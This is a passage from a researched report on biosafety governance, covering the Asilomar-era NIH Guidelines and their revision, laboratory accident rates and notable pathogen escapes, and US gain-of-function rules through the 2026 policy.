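A rough calculation shows what this adds to physical barriers. If N is the number of bacteria in the culture, f the fraction that escapes the laboratory and s the fraction of escapees that survives, the expected number of survivors is

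N × f × s

A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria. If the physical barriers let out one in a million, a million bacteria escape. With an ordinary host that survives well, up to a million of them stay alive outside. With a host that meets the standard, the expected number of survivors is 0.01, or one survivor in every hundred such escapes.

The multiplication assumes that the barriers fail independently, as it does with two air filters in a row. That assumption is safer here, because a badly fitted filter doesn't affect whether a bacterium can build a cell wall. The main weak point is a mix-up of strains, since a technician who grows the wrong bacterium loses all the protection the disabled one provides.

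The NIH Guidelines, issued on 23 June 1976, combined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with three grades of host bacterium. The first grade was K-12, the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*. The second met the survival standard, and the third had also passed tests outside the culture dish. For some experiments, researchers could choose between stricter physical containment and a weaker bacterium. Scientists who took NIH money had to comply, while others did so voluntarily.

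Britain took a different approach in the same year. Its Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group judged proposals case by case, and its members included scientists, laboratory employees and representatives of the public. The British code was stricter than NIH's on physical containment and less detailed on biological containment.

### What the tests found

The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading scientists, wanted the risks measured. In February 1976, its advisory committee on recombinant DNA called the coming NIH rules "the upper limit of stringency necessary" and planned an experiment to test for the danger that had stopped Mertz.

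The researchers chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice. They joined its DNA to carrier DNA that *E. coli* could copy and measured how well the recombinant molecules infected mouse cells. They needed the British advisory group's approval and a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, and the project took two years. Cassata and de Chadarevian report that none of the recombinants was as infective as polyoma DNA alone, and most were much less so.

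This is good evidence about one virus and one species of bacterium. It did not rule out danger from other combinations, and EMBO had designed its programme partly in the hope of getting the rules relaxed. But the experiment could have found a danger, and its result fitted other research. By 1977, scientists agreed that K-12 was a safe host. They had also found that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, so a bacterium with a stray piece of animal DNA would probably not make the animal protein. Later research showed that DNA often moves between species in nature, which made the hybrids less novel than they had seemed.

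In January 1978, without waiting for the polyoma results, NIH joined EMBO in bringing virologists to a workshop at Ascot, England. The virologists concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in bacteria was no riskier than working with the virus itself, and usually less risky. Laboratories already handled many of these viruses with moderate precautions, so it made little sense to require the strictest containment for pieces of them. NIH put most of the workshop's recommendations into the revised Guidelines of December 1978, which also suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. The final polyoma results, which EMBO's committee discussed in February 1980, mainly confirmed a decision already made.

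### Rules that were hard to change

NIH included no procedure for revision in the 1976 Guidelines. The omission mattered more because the field was new and the evidence changed within months. Officials had to work out how to amend the rules while scientists, foreign governments and local activists were pressing them.

EMBO's committee recommended relaxing the rules significantly in November 1977, and NIH held public hearings the following month, but the revised rules came out 13 months after the recommendation. In the meantime, European scientists put fragments of adenovirus, a common animal virus, into bacteria in a P3 laboratory with a French commission's approval. American scientists needed a stricter P4 laboratory for the same work. John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, told the NIH hearing about the European position, and the *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing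 studies that the US still barred.

Delays like this also weakened respect for the rules. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid called pBR322 to clone the rat gene for insulin. He thought NIH had cleared the plasmid, but it was only "approved", and he was not allowed to use it until it was "certified". According to Yi, his colleagues discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept studying the clones for a time before destroying them. When the group published the work using a different, certified plasmid, others doubted that it had done the experiment as described, because it had finished only three weeks after that plasmid was certified. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory in this period wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

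The plasmid was probably no threat to anyone. But if researchers learn to treat one rule as a formality, they may do the same with a rule that matters.

Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, and Boyer did not want to work in one. Genentech, the company he had co-founded in 1976, legally avoided the requirement by paying chemists to build an artificial insulin gene. The Guidelines addressed the danger of unknown animal and viral fragments, which an artificial gene did not contain. By September 1978 the company's bacteria were making insulin. The rules had led Genentech to use a safer method, and the patents on it became fundamental to the biotechnology industry.

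Other adjustments wasted money. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-containment facility that became obsolete soon after it was finished, because the rules that had made it necessary were gone.

A common estimate is that research lost two or three years at most. That is plausible for the field as a whole, which had a seven-month pause, then 16 months of interim advice, then rules that many laboratories were not yet equipped to meet. But experiments like the one Berg halted waited longer. US scientists who wanted to clone DNA from animal viruses faced a moratorium or very strict containment from July 1974 until December 1978, almost four and a half years.

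### Who was in the room

Admirers of Asilomar see it as a model of scientists governing themselves. The scientists warned about the dangers of their own work before anyone was hurt, gave up experiments they wanted to do, and produced rules that funding agencies in several countries adopted. For the next three decades, EMBO cited its part in the affair as proof that it should advise European governments on molecular biology.

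The meeting was not open to everyone, however. Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* ("a controversy on tape"), counts 155 participants, including 16 journalists, three lawyers and one medical ethicist. Most of the rest were molecular biologists. At the opening session David Baltimore, one of the organisers, set aside the genetic engineering of humans and the military use of the new methods. Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, had wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the direction of research. The organisers considered inviting him but decided not to.

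By leaving out ethics and weapons, the scientists kept a short meeting to a question they could answer. Their silence about money is harder to defend. In November 1974, with the moratorium in force, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's techniques. Berg knew, and worried that publicity would derail the talks on safety. When a scientist who had worked with Cohen asked him about the patent at Asilomar, Cohen refused to discuss it. Many of the people voting on the rules therefore did not know that some colleagues, or those colleagues' universities, stood to profit from the techniques.

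Stanford later argued that the patent would help safety because the university could require licensees to follow the NIH Guidelines. This was reasonable, since companies without NIH money had no other obligation to comply. But Yi finds little evidence that it worked, and the race to clone insulin suggests that commercial pressure discouraged compliance.

The public had its say later, at the local level. In 1976 residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory. The city council held two hearings and set up a citizens' committee, and in 1977 it passed the first local law on recombinant DNA research in the United States. The field stayed despite the law, and Cambridge is now a world centre of biotechnology. Many writers have treated the episode as a model of public participation. Leber thinks they exaggerated it, as did the historians who recorded the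 interviews on which much of the story is based.

The narrow guest list may also have made the scientists' estimates worse. Grace notes that judging the risk required expertise in virology, bacteriology and the epidemiology of infectious disease, and that the participants probably lacked some of it. Stanley Falkow, who studied bacterial plasmids and served on one of the working groups, complained that virologists' interests dominated and that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with microorganisms. Someone who had long studied how bacteria fail to colonise the gut might have worried less about K-12. The exclusivity that some critics object to may therefore have contributed to the alarmism that others object to.

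### Whether the alarm was a mistake

Eminent scientists argued early on that the alarm was needless. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the moratorium letter but soon changed his mind. At the end of the conference he voted against the organisers' document, as did Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate whom Berg had consulted before halting his own experiment.

The minority was closer to the truth about the hazard than the majority. The best evidence comes from after the rules were loosened, because containment might explain a good safety record under strict rules. NIH kept relaxing the Guidelines until, by 2015, they placed few constraints on recombinant DNA work. Laboratories did far more of this work with far weaker barriers, and the feared epidemics never came.

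The moratorium may still have been justified. If the break-even test for delays uses one year of the postponed experiments as its unit of loss, seven months counts as about 0.6 units. Suppose that a cancer-causing bacterium loose in the population would have been 1,000 times as bad as losing a year of those experiments, which seems a modest figure. The pause was then worthwhile if it, and the precautions it gave people time to arrange, lowered the chance of that outcome by more than 0.06 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,700. In July 1974 nobody had the evidence to rule out a reduction that large.

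The same calculation gives a different result for 1978. By then more laboratories wanted to use the technique, so each month of restriction held up more research, and virologists had a good argument that the strictest containment added almost no safety for most viral DNA. The scientists can be excused for not knowing in 1974 what the tests would find, but it is harder to excuse rules that could not be changed quickly once the results were in. If NIH had given the Guidelines a working procedure for revision, much of the dispute over lost time might have been about months rather than years.

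Some of the precautions would have been useful even if the danger had been imaginary. Grace, who wrote her study to see how far Asilomar resembled preparations for artificial intelligence, applied this test to each measure. She found little such benefit from the moratorium. Physical containment was the exception, because scientists from other fields had been moving into work with viruses without any safety training. Berg, who had reason for concern given the antibodies in his own staff's blood, later named better laboratory practice as one of Asilomar's most important results.

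If we judge the moratorium by what people knew at the time, we must judge the organisers' decision to leave out biological weapons the same way. Baltimore said decades later that natural organisms still made more promising weapons than artificial ones, so the omission did little visible harm. But nobody knew that in 1975, and the organisers did not name anyone else to take up the question.

### The draft that would replace the Guidelines

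Asilomar led NIH to write its Guidelines for a technique, genetic engineering, which left American biosafety with an odd boundary. The Guidelines could apply to a harmless bacterium with one foreign gene but not to a dangerous microbe straight from nature. Over the years NIH removed requirements that no longer seemed useful. In 2019, for example, it ended its advisory committee's review of individual experiments that transfer genes into patients, but it kept the Guidelines limited to genetic engineering.

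On 19 August 2026 NIH proposed to move it. Under the draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the rules would cover biomedical laboratory research that may endanger human health and that involves any of the following:

- natural microbes that cause disease in people
- genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms other than plants
- toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that can cause disease) and similar proteins

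An institution that receives any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all such research, whoever paid for it. A company with no NIH money would still not be covered. Critics of the first Guidelines complained about the same gap in 1976. NIH has asked for ideas on how to encourage such laboratories to comply voluntarily.

CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, a guide from a research-training organisation, describes the draft's three tiers of review. Work in the top tier would need approval from both NIH and the institution's biosafety committee. The full committee would review the middle tier. For lower-risk work, one member or a small group could approve a project on the committee's behalf, which the current Guidelines forbid. NIH's (2026) comparison of the old and new rules lists natural Risk Group 2 microbes and modified Risk Group 1 microbes among the candidates for this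 lighter review. A laboratory that studies unmodified *Salmonella* would therefore come under the policy for the first time, but might need approval from only one committee member.

NIH would also give up some control over lowering containment levels. At present a committee needs NIH's approval to lower the level for any project. Under the draft, NIH would decide only the first request for a given Risk Group 3 or 4 agent, and committees would decide later requests and all those for Risk Group 2. This should spare researchers some of the waiting that caused so much trouble in 1977, but it relies more on committees whose members mostly work for the institution they are judging.

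The comment period ended on 19 October 2026, but NIH had not announced a final version of the new policy by early December. Until it does, the existing Guidelines, which succeeded the 1976 rules, still apply, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. The new policy would take effect six months after publication, so laboratories will follow the existing Guidelines until at least June 2027.

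## How often does laboratory containment fail, and why?

NIH's draft policy would leave more decisions about containment to local committees. To make them well, a committee would need to know how often accidents happen at each biosafety level, and nobody has a worldwide figure. Researchers have described hundreds of accidents, but they can seldom say how much laboratory work was done in total, so they can seldom calculate a rate. Canada comes closest to having one.

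The records mix events that differ greatly in seriousness. An exposure is contact with a microbe that could cause an infection, such as a jab from a used needle. A laboratory-acquired infection is one caught through laboratory work. In an escape, the microbe gets out of the laboratory, perhaps down a drain, in a parcel or inside an infected worker. Most exposures do no lasting harm. In Canada, about 96% of people exposed in laboratories never develop an infection.

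### What published reports can show

For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched journals, news reports and accident databases. They found 309 people with laboratory-acquired infections, caused by 51 pathogens, and eight deaths. Garbuglia and colleagues give the total as 309 incidents, but there were far fewer incidents than infected people, because one incident can infect many. About half of the patients (154) had *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning. Of these, 109 were part of a single American outbreak across 38 states, which infected students in teaching laboratories, staff in clinical laboratories, and some children who lived with them.

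The review's best-known result is that procedural errors caused 69.3% of the infections. That figure also depends heavily on *Salmonella*, because the reviewers put 150 of the 154 Typhimurium cases in this category. Without the Typhimurium cases, procedural errors account for 64 of the remaining 155 infections, or 41%. The category is also broad, covering any known or suspected breach of safety procedure, including inadequate training. It would include both a technician who ignored the rules and one who was never taught them, although the remedies are quite different.

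In other reviews, the causes of many infections are unclear. In *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (2025), Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues collected 712 infections from 2000 to 2024 and concluded that most causes are unknown or under-reported. In *A Review of Accidental Aerosol Generation in Laboratories and Laboratory-associated Infections* (2025), Ravnholdt, Ratnesar-Shumate and Santarpia examined 125 infections probably acquired by inhalation. The original reports attributed 101 of them only to unspecified laboratory procedures. Sulkin and Pike also could not identify a specific cause for most of the infections in their 1951 survey.

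*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) gives the fullest list of exposure events involving the most dangerous microbes. It includes only pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards, and it records 71 events, ranging from deliberate attacks to a researcher's needle injury. The list can't be used to calculate a rate, because Manheim and Lewis did not search systematically and their table contains mistakes, such as listing smallpox as a bacterium.

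The list of 71 events is more useful for checking how complete other lists are. An earlier review of articles in PubMed, the main database of medical research, had found only three of them. Many of the others became public because a campaign group called the Sunshine Project asked American universities for their accident records from 2003 to 2006. The universities answered only a fraction of the requests. The cluster of American accidents in those years is therefore partly a result of the group's requests.

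People have good reasons to keep quiet about an accident. Manheim and Lewis point out that a worker may be blamed even after taking every precaution, and that the laboratory may lose its funding. Governments that sponsor the research also have reputations to protect.

### The missing denominator

To calculate an accident rate, researchers need the number of accidents and some measure of the work done, such as hours at the bench, but for most of the world they have neither. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* reports that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. Most governments don't count laboratory workers or their hours either. Even the number of BSL-4 laboratories is uncertain, because sources give conflicting totals.

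A country that reports more laboratory infections than its neighbour may have more dangerous laboratories, but it may also do more laboratory work or have staff who are more willing to report. The United States accounted for 238 of the 309 infections in the review by Blacksell and colleagues, but American laboratories are unlikely to cause three-quarters of the world's cases.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. Reported infections seem to have fallen since Sulkin and Pike's surveys, and better practice may well be the reason. But most of the infections their questionnaires found were unpublished, and a modern review that relies on publications would miss such infections.

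For the microbes on the US select agent list, a rough rate is possible. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, CDC received 639 reports of releases from 2004 to 2010. Eleven of these involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person. In 2010, 10,639 workers had permission to handle the listed agents. If the workforce was about that size throughout the seven years, the rate was

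11 / (10,639 × 7) ≈ 0.00015

or 1.5 infections per 10,000 approved workers a year. That is low, but some approved workers may rarely have handled the agents, and Manheim and Lewis found that the official reports omitted several accidents already known to the public.

### Why Canada's figures are better

Since December 2015, Canadian laboratories that work with microbes in Risk Group 2 or above have had to report accidents to a national system. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 928 reports from 2016 to 2022. After investigation, officials confirmed 361 exposure incidents and ruled out 101 reports. Another 355 reports concerned problems without an exposure, mostly the discovery of a microbe that the laboratory's licence did not cover. The remaining 111 were notices of matters such as planned building changes.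 The 361 incidents exposed 781 people, of whom 28 had a confirmed or suspected infection or developed antibodies that indicated one.

These figures have advantages over a search of journals. The law requires laboratories to file the reports, all of them use the same form, and government staff check it. Inspectors also compare a laboratory's reports with its internal accident log. Each of these laboratories needs a licence, so the number of licences provides a rough denominator for calculating rates.

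The rates still need careful interpretation. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025).

| Year | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure incidents per 100 licences | 5.1 | 4.6 | 9.4 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 6.7 |

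Nobody knows why the rate doubled in 2018. Laboratories may have had more accidents, or they may have become more used to reporting them. The pandemic then closed some laboratories and made others busier, which makes later changes in the rate hard to interpret. Changes in the causes are also hard to track. In March 2018 officials added examples of "human factors" to the form, and that year the share of causes under this heading rose from 13% to 22%. The new examples probably explain at least part of that rise.

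Even mandatory reporting misses accidents that nobody notices. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine confirmed infections. In five, staff recognised the exposure only after the worker fell ill, and all five workers had swallowed the microbe or were presumed to have done so. Similar exposures that caused no illness would be missing from the count.

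### What 3.8 per 100 means over ten years

Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022*, counted 40 exposure incidents among 1,048 licences in 2022, or 3.8 per 100. (A later correction removed one incident, which is why the table has 3.7.) At that rate, an average licence has a 96.2% chance of getting through a year without an exposure. The chance of at least one exposure in ten years is

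1 − 0.962¹⁰ ≈ 0.32

or about 32%. A laboratory director who has had no accident in a decade therefore has only weak evidence of being safer than average, because about two-thirds of average laboratories would have the same record.

But 2022 had the lowest rate in the series. At the 2024 rate, the ten-year chance is about 50%.

The calculation also treats all licences as alike, but incident rates differ by sector. In 2022, government veterinary laboratories had 25 incidents per 100 licences and public health laboratories had 17. If those rates persisted, the chance of at least one incident in ten years would be over 90% for a veterinary laboratory and over 80% for a public health one. Private companies averaged about 1.2 incidents per 100 licences a year from 2016 to 2023, which would give a ten-year chance of about 11%. Some of these sectors have few licences, so one or two accidents can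 change their rates substantially.

When risks are this uneven, even the 32% is too high for a licence picked at random. Suppose a tenth of licences have 20 incidents per 100 a year and the rest have 2. The average is still 3.8. But the chance of an exposure within ten years is 89% in the risky group and 18% in the other, which gives

0.1 × 0.89 + 0.9 × 0.18 ≈ 0.25

or 25% overall. The risky laboratories have repeated accidents, which raise the average without adding to the number of laboratories that have had one.

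Licences also cover different amounts of work, since a licence may belong to a small company or a busy hospital. Incidents vary in size too. One accident in 2022 may have caused 47 people to inhale *Brucella* bacteria, which cause a long-lasting fever. Those 47 people were half of everyone exposed in Canada that year.

### Five failures

The accidents that changed policy were unusual ones, and in each of them a different barrier gave way.

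In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox and died. She worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory but apparently never entered it. The government's inquiry concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory and had probably travelled through a service duct. A court nevertheless cleared the university of safety offences, and Manheim and Lewis say the route is still conjecture. Afterwards laboratories around the world destroyed or gave up their smallpox stocks, until only two officially held the virus, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union.

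Poor maintenance caused the anthrax release from a secret plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. Workers removed a clogged exhaust filter, and nobody replaced it before the machines ran again for several hours. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, report that staff had already complained about clogged filters and neglected checks. Soviet figures gave 66 deaths, while witnesses spoke of about 105. The authorities lied about the cause, blaming contaminated meat, and had more than 100 stray dogs and other animals killed. Laboratories elsewhere had no official account to learn from until 13 years later, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident and banned the weapons programme behind it.

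The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003, but over the next ten months the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The Singapore patient was a student working on West Nile virus who did not know that SARS virus had contaminated the sample. Investigators there also found poor training and record-keeping. Only the Beijing infections spread. Blacksell and colleagues count 11 cases and 747 people exposed, and the mother of one researcher died. WHO named breaches of safety rules as the probable cause. In 2004 China issued national laboratory regulations that made violators legally liable. Singapore passed a law on dangerous microbes in 2005 and now requires laboratories to report infections and accidents with certain agents.

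In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright, in southern England, that housed a government-funded institute and a vaccine company. Staff knew that the first disinfection step did not make the wastewater safe, so the pipes carrying it to final treatment were part of the containment. Nobody had inspected or maintained the pipes properly, and an independent review found that they had very likely leaked. Officials ordered herds slaughtered at four locations, and Britain could not export meat freely for months. The government then moved inspection of such laboratories from the agriculture department, which also funded research at Pirbright, to the national workplace safety regulator.

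The American lapses of 2014 happened at some of the agencies that write the safety rules. CDC staff failed to kill anthrax bacteria before passing them to colleagues who believed the samples were harmless. CDC's influenza laboratory let a dangerous bird flu strain contaminate a milder one and sent the mixture to an Agriculture Department laboratory, which discovered the mistake. On the NIH campus, staff found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room that belonged to another agency. Nobody fell ill. CDC's own investigation of the anthrax incident treated the lack of an approved written plan for the work as the main factor. CDC suspended shipments from its high-containment laboratories, and federal agencies searched their storage areas.

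Other laboratories made the same anthrax mistake before and after CDC did. A British government veterinary laboratory sent out live anthrax in 2012, and in 2015 the US Army discovered that its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been shipping it too.

Other accidents have been larger than these five. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released *Brucella*, which infected 10,528 people. That is 34 times the number of laboratory-acquired infections that Blacksell and colleagues found worldwide over more than two decades. In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s returned and infected millions. Dhawan and colleagues attribute it to an accidental release, possibly during vaccine research, though nobody has identified the laboratory. A single escape on this scale can do more harm than decades of needle injuries, so a low average accident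 rate is little reassurance about the worst cases.

Scientists and governments disagree about whether the virus that causes COVID-19 first reached people from infected animals or through a research-related accident in Wuhan, China. The evidence is inconclusive, and Dhawan and colleagues class the origin as unknown.

### Which barriers fail, and whether higher levels are safer

Lapses in everyday practice far outnumber equipment failures. Balbontin and colleagues found that needles and other sharp objects accounted for 23% of the entries describing how laboratory exposures in Canada happened, procedural problems for another 23%, and equipment for 5%. But laboratories named an average of 2.4 underlying causes for each exposure, so one person's mistake is seldom the whole explanation. Someone who skips a step may have been following a badly written procedure, or working for a manager who allowed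 too little time.

In some of the most worrying cases, staff did not use working barriers because they thought the material was harmless. That happened in Singapore in 2003 and at CDC in 2014, and it seems to be common in hospitals. Tran and colleagues report that procedural exposures in 2024 frequently involved staff who examined cultures on an open bench without knowing that the cultures contained a higher-risk pathogen. A better cabinet would not have helped these workers. Requiring staff to treat every unidentified culture as dangerous might have, but it would slow down a lot of routine work.

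Escapes that reach the public have a different pattern. In *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, Dhawan, Lim and colleagues analysed 1,126 incidents, 148 of which led to outbreaks of at least five cases. Failure to inactivate a microbe, and leaks through wastewater or air, contributed to both outbreaks and deaths. A laboratory that concentrates on needle injuries could easily overlook these faults in the last barrier between it and the public.

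Raw counts of infections and escapes don't show which biosafety levels are safest. Of the 309 infections in the review by Blacksell and colleagues, 81% involved Risk Group 2 microbes and only 1%, or three people, involved Risk Group 4, but far more people handle Risk Group 2 microbes. Of the 16 escapes in the same review, 12 involved Risk Group 3 microbes and three involved Risk Group 2. That doesn't prove that high containment leaks more, since an escape of anthrax is much more likely to make the news than an escape of *Salmonella*.

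The analysis of 1,126 incidents provides better evidence because it allowed for differences between pathogens. Incidents at higher-containment laboratories were less likely to end in deaths or outbreaks, which is good reason to think that the extra barriers limit the damage. The analysis does not show that accidents are rarer there, because the data include only laboratories that had an incident.

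Canada's figures cannot fill the gap yet. In 2024, Risk Group 3 microbes made up 36% of the identified agents in exposures, although only about 7% of licences were for that group or for the security-sensitive agents within it. Taken at face value, this suggests that Risk Group 3 laboratories are unusually accident-prone. But some of those exposures must have been in hospital laboratories with Risk Group 2 licences, where a patient's sample turned out to contain something worse. No exposure that year involved Risk Group 4, for which Canada had only two licences. If both had carried exactly the national average risk, the chance of seeing no accident would still have been

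(1 − 0.0675)² ≈ 0.87

or 87%, so the clean record says almost nothing about whether those laboratories are safer.

Better data would require little new science. In *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026) described the jobs, education and experience of 1,058 people involved in exposures from 2016 to 2024. They could not work out which groups faced the highest risk, because Canada does not collect data on how many people work in each laboratory or for how many hours. Without those figures, nobody can compare the risk of an hour's work at BSL-4 with that of an hour at BSL-2.

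## Who decides that an experiment is too dangerous to do?

Some scientists think containment is not enough for a small class of experiments. If a laboratory gives a virus the ability to cause a pandemic, a single escape could kill millions of people, so someone might have to refuse to allow the experiment. The United States, which pays for much of the world's research on pathogens, has been debating since 2011 who should make that decision and which experiments they should refuse.

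Gain-of-function research, in the broad sense, is any research that gives an organism a new or enhanced property. The dispute is over work that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Hardly anyone objects to putting an insulin gene into a bacterium, which also fits the broad definition.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, each produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets are the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. Wild H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

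The researchers argued that their results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics thought this benefit was small and objected that the teams had created the kind of virus everyone feared and were about to publish their methods.

Nobody outside the normal grant process had decided whether the experiments should happen. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, saw the papers only when they were ready for publication. The viruses already existed by then, so the board could influence only who learned about them. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals leave out key details. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, it changed its mind, unanimously about Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 about Fouchier's, and the journals published both papers in full.

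In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in work to make H5N1 more transmissible. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that it lasted a year. Like the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, the pause was voluntary and had no inspectors. It was also very narrow, since it applied to no other research.

In March 2012, the US government told funding agencies to look for seven kinds of experiment with any of 15 listed microbes and toxins. It added special requirements for H5N1 in February 2013, and a 2014 policy gave universities a share of the oversight work. Under these policies, a researcher who did one of the seven kinds of experiment with an unlisted virus did not have to tell anyone.

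### The funding pause and the panel that followed

Laboratory lapses at CDC and NIH in 2014 made it harder to believe that the best laboratories would never let a virus out, although none of the lapses involved a gain-of-function experiment. In response, on 17 October the White House stopped new federal funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily.

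According to Francis Collins, then NIH's director, the pause halted 21 projects, and NIH later made exceptions for ten of them. The pause did not cover other pathogens or work done without federal money.

The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review framework. Under the framework, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services examined certain proposals before NIH funded them. Unlike in 2011, the review came before the experiment. But the panel reviewed only the proposals that NIH sent it, and NIH sent only a handful in the first five years.

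One reason was the framework's definition, which covered only pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. COVID-19 kills a small share of the people it infects but devastated the world because it is so contagious, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) pointed out in the *New York Times*. A virus like that might not have qualified for review.

Another gap became apparent in 2022, when scientists at Boston University made a hybrid of two strains of the COVID-19 virus. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* reports that university officials considered the study exempt from the rules because it was not federally funded.

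### Two replacements in two years

The biosecurity board began work on a reform in January 2020 but put it aside because its members were busy with the pandemic. It finished in January 2023 (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023), and the White House issued a new policy in May 2024. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the overhaul to COVID-19 and to concern about US-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan. The new policy merged the rules of 2012, 2014 and 2017 and sent more studies to special review, though fewer than a proposal from the previous year would have.

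Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had pressed for tighter rules since the bird flu papers, gave the 2024 policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" than the old guidance. He was disappointed that the public would still get no detailed information about the risky projects under review.

Agencies were to start applying the policy on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to replace it. The order also told agencies to suspend federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research". Several experts called the order's definition of that term vague and too broad. At the signing Jay Bhattacharya, the new director of NIH, argued that such research does not protect anyone from pandemics and might cause one by accident.

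In June 2025 NIH issued a notice on terminating or suspending projects (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025). Researchers whose grants NIH had not already identified got 13 days to report any work that met the definition (Washington Examiner, *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*). The replacement policy was due on 2 September 2025. Later that month Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, noted that the deadline had passed and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky virology. The policy came out in July 2026, more than ten months late. Until then, researchers with suspended projects had no review body to apply to.

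### How the 2026 policy works

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* is dated 20 July 2026. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. All earlier federal rules had either paused such work or sent it to reviewers.

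A scientist who wants federal money for any life sciences research must first compare the plan with a two-part definition. The first part is a list of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful (which includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules)
- disrupting a useful immune response to it, or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resistant to drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
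- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or rebuilding an agent that is eradicated or extinct.

The plan meets the first part if it aims at one of these outcomes or has a "substantial risk" of producing one. It meets the second part if the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge of hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses for an important farm product. Research that meets both parts cannot receive federal funding.

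The seven outcomes are so broad that the decision depends almost entirely on the second part, which is how bad the consequences could be. For example, microbiologists who test a new antibiotic routinely check whether bacteria become resistant to it, and "biological agent" includes microbes that harm only plants or spoil materials. The policy gives no probability or number of deaths for judging the consequences.

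The opening paragraph describes work that nobody should do "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition tells readers to weigh the possible benefits for vaccines and drugs against the harm. Oddly, then, reviewers have to consider a project's benefits to decide whether it is work that no benefit can justify.

"Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research falls between the banned and the permitted, and covers work that might produce one of the outcomes. Work belongs in this category only if experts think the outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. The government can fund this work only after a review concludes that it is not the banned kind.

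The investigator attests in writing whether the project falls into either category, and a designated official at the institution certifies the application under penalty of law. If the answer is "possibly", the investigator and an institutional review entity (a committee of at least five qualified people without conflicts of interest) write a first analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency is interested in funding the project, they then write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk.

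Unlike anything in the biosafety manuals, that plan must change the experiment so that the dangerous result will not occur. The policy does not accept a plan for doing the dangerous work safely, so a team that offers to move from BSL-3 to BSL-4 has not met the requirement.

The file next goes to a single independent review body for the whole government, with members from fields such as microbiology, law enforcement and ethics. It should answer within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or for urgent national security work. The funding agencies set up this body, and it makes a recommendation to the agency, which makes the final funding decision. Bhattacharya's statement that funders will no longer be able to grade their own homework is therefore mostly, but not entirely, right.

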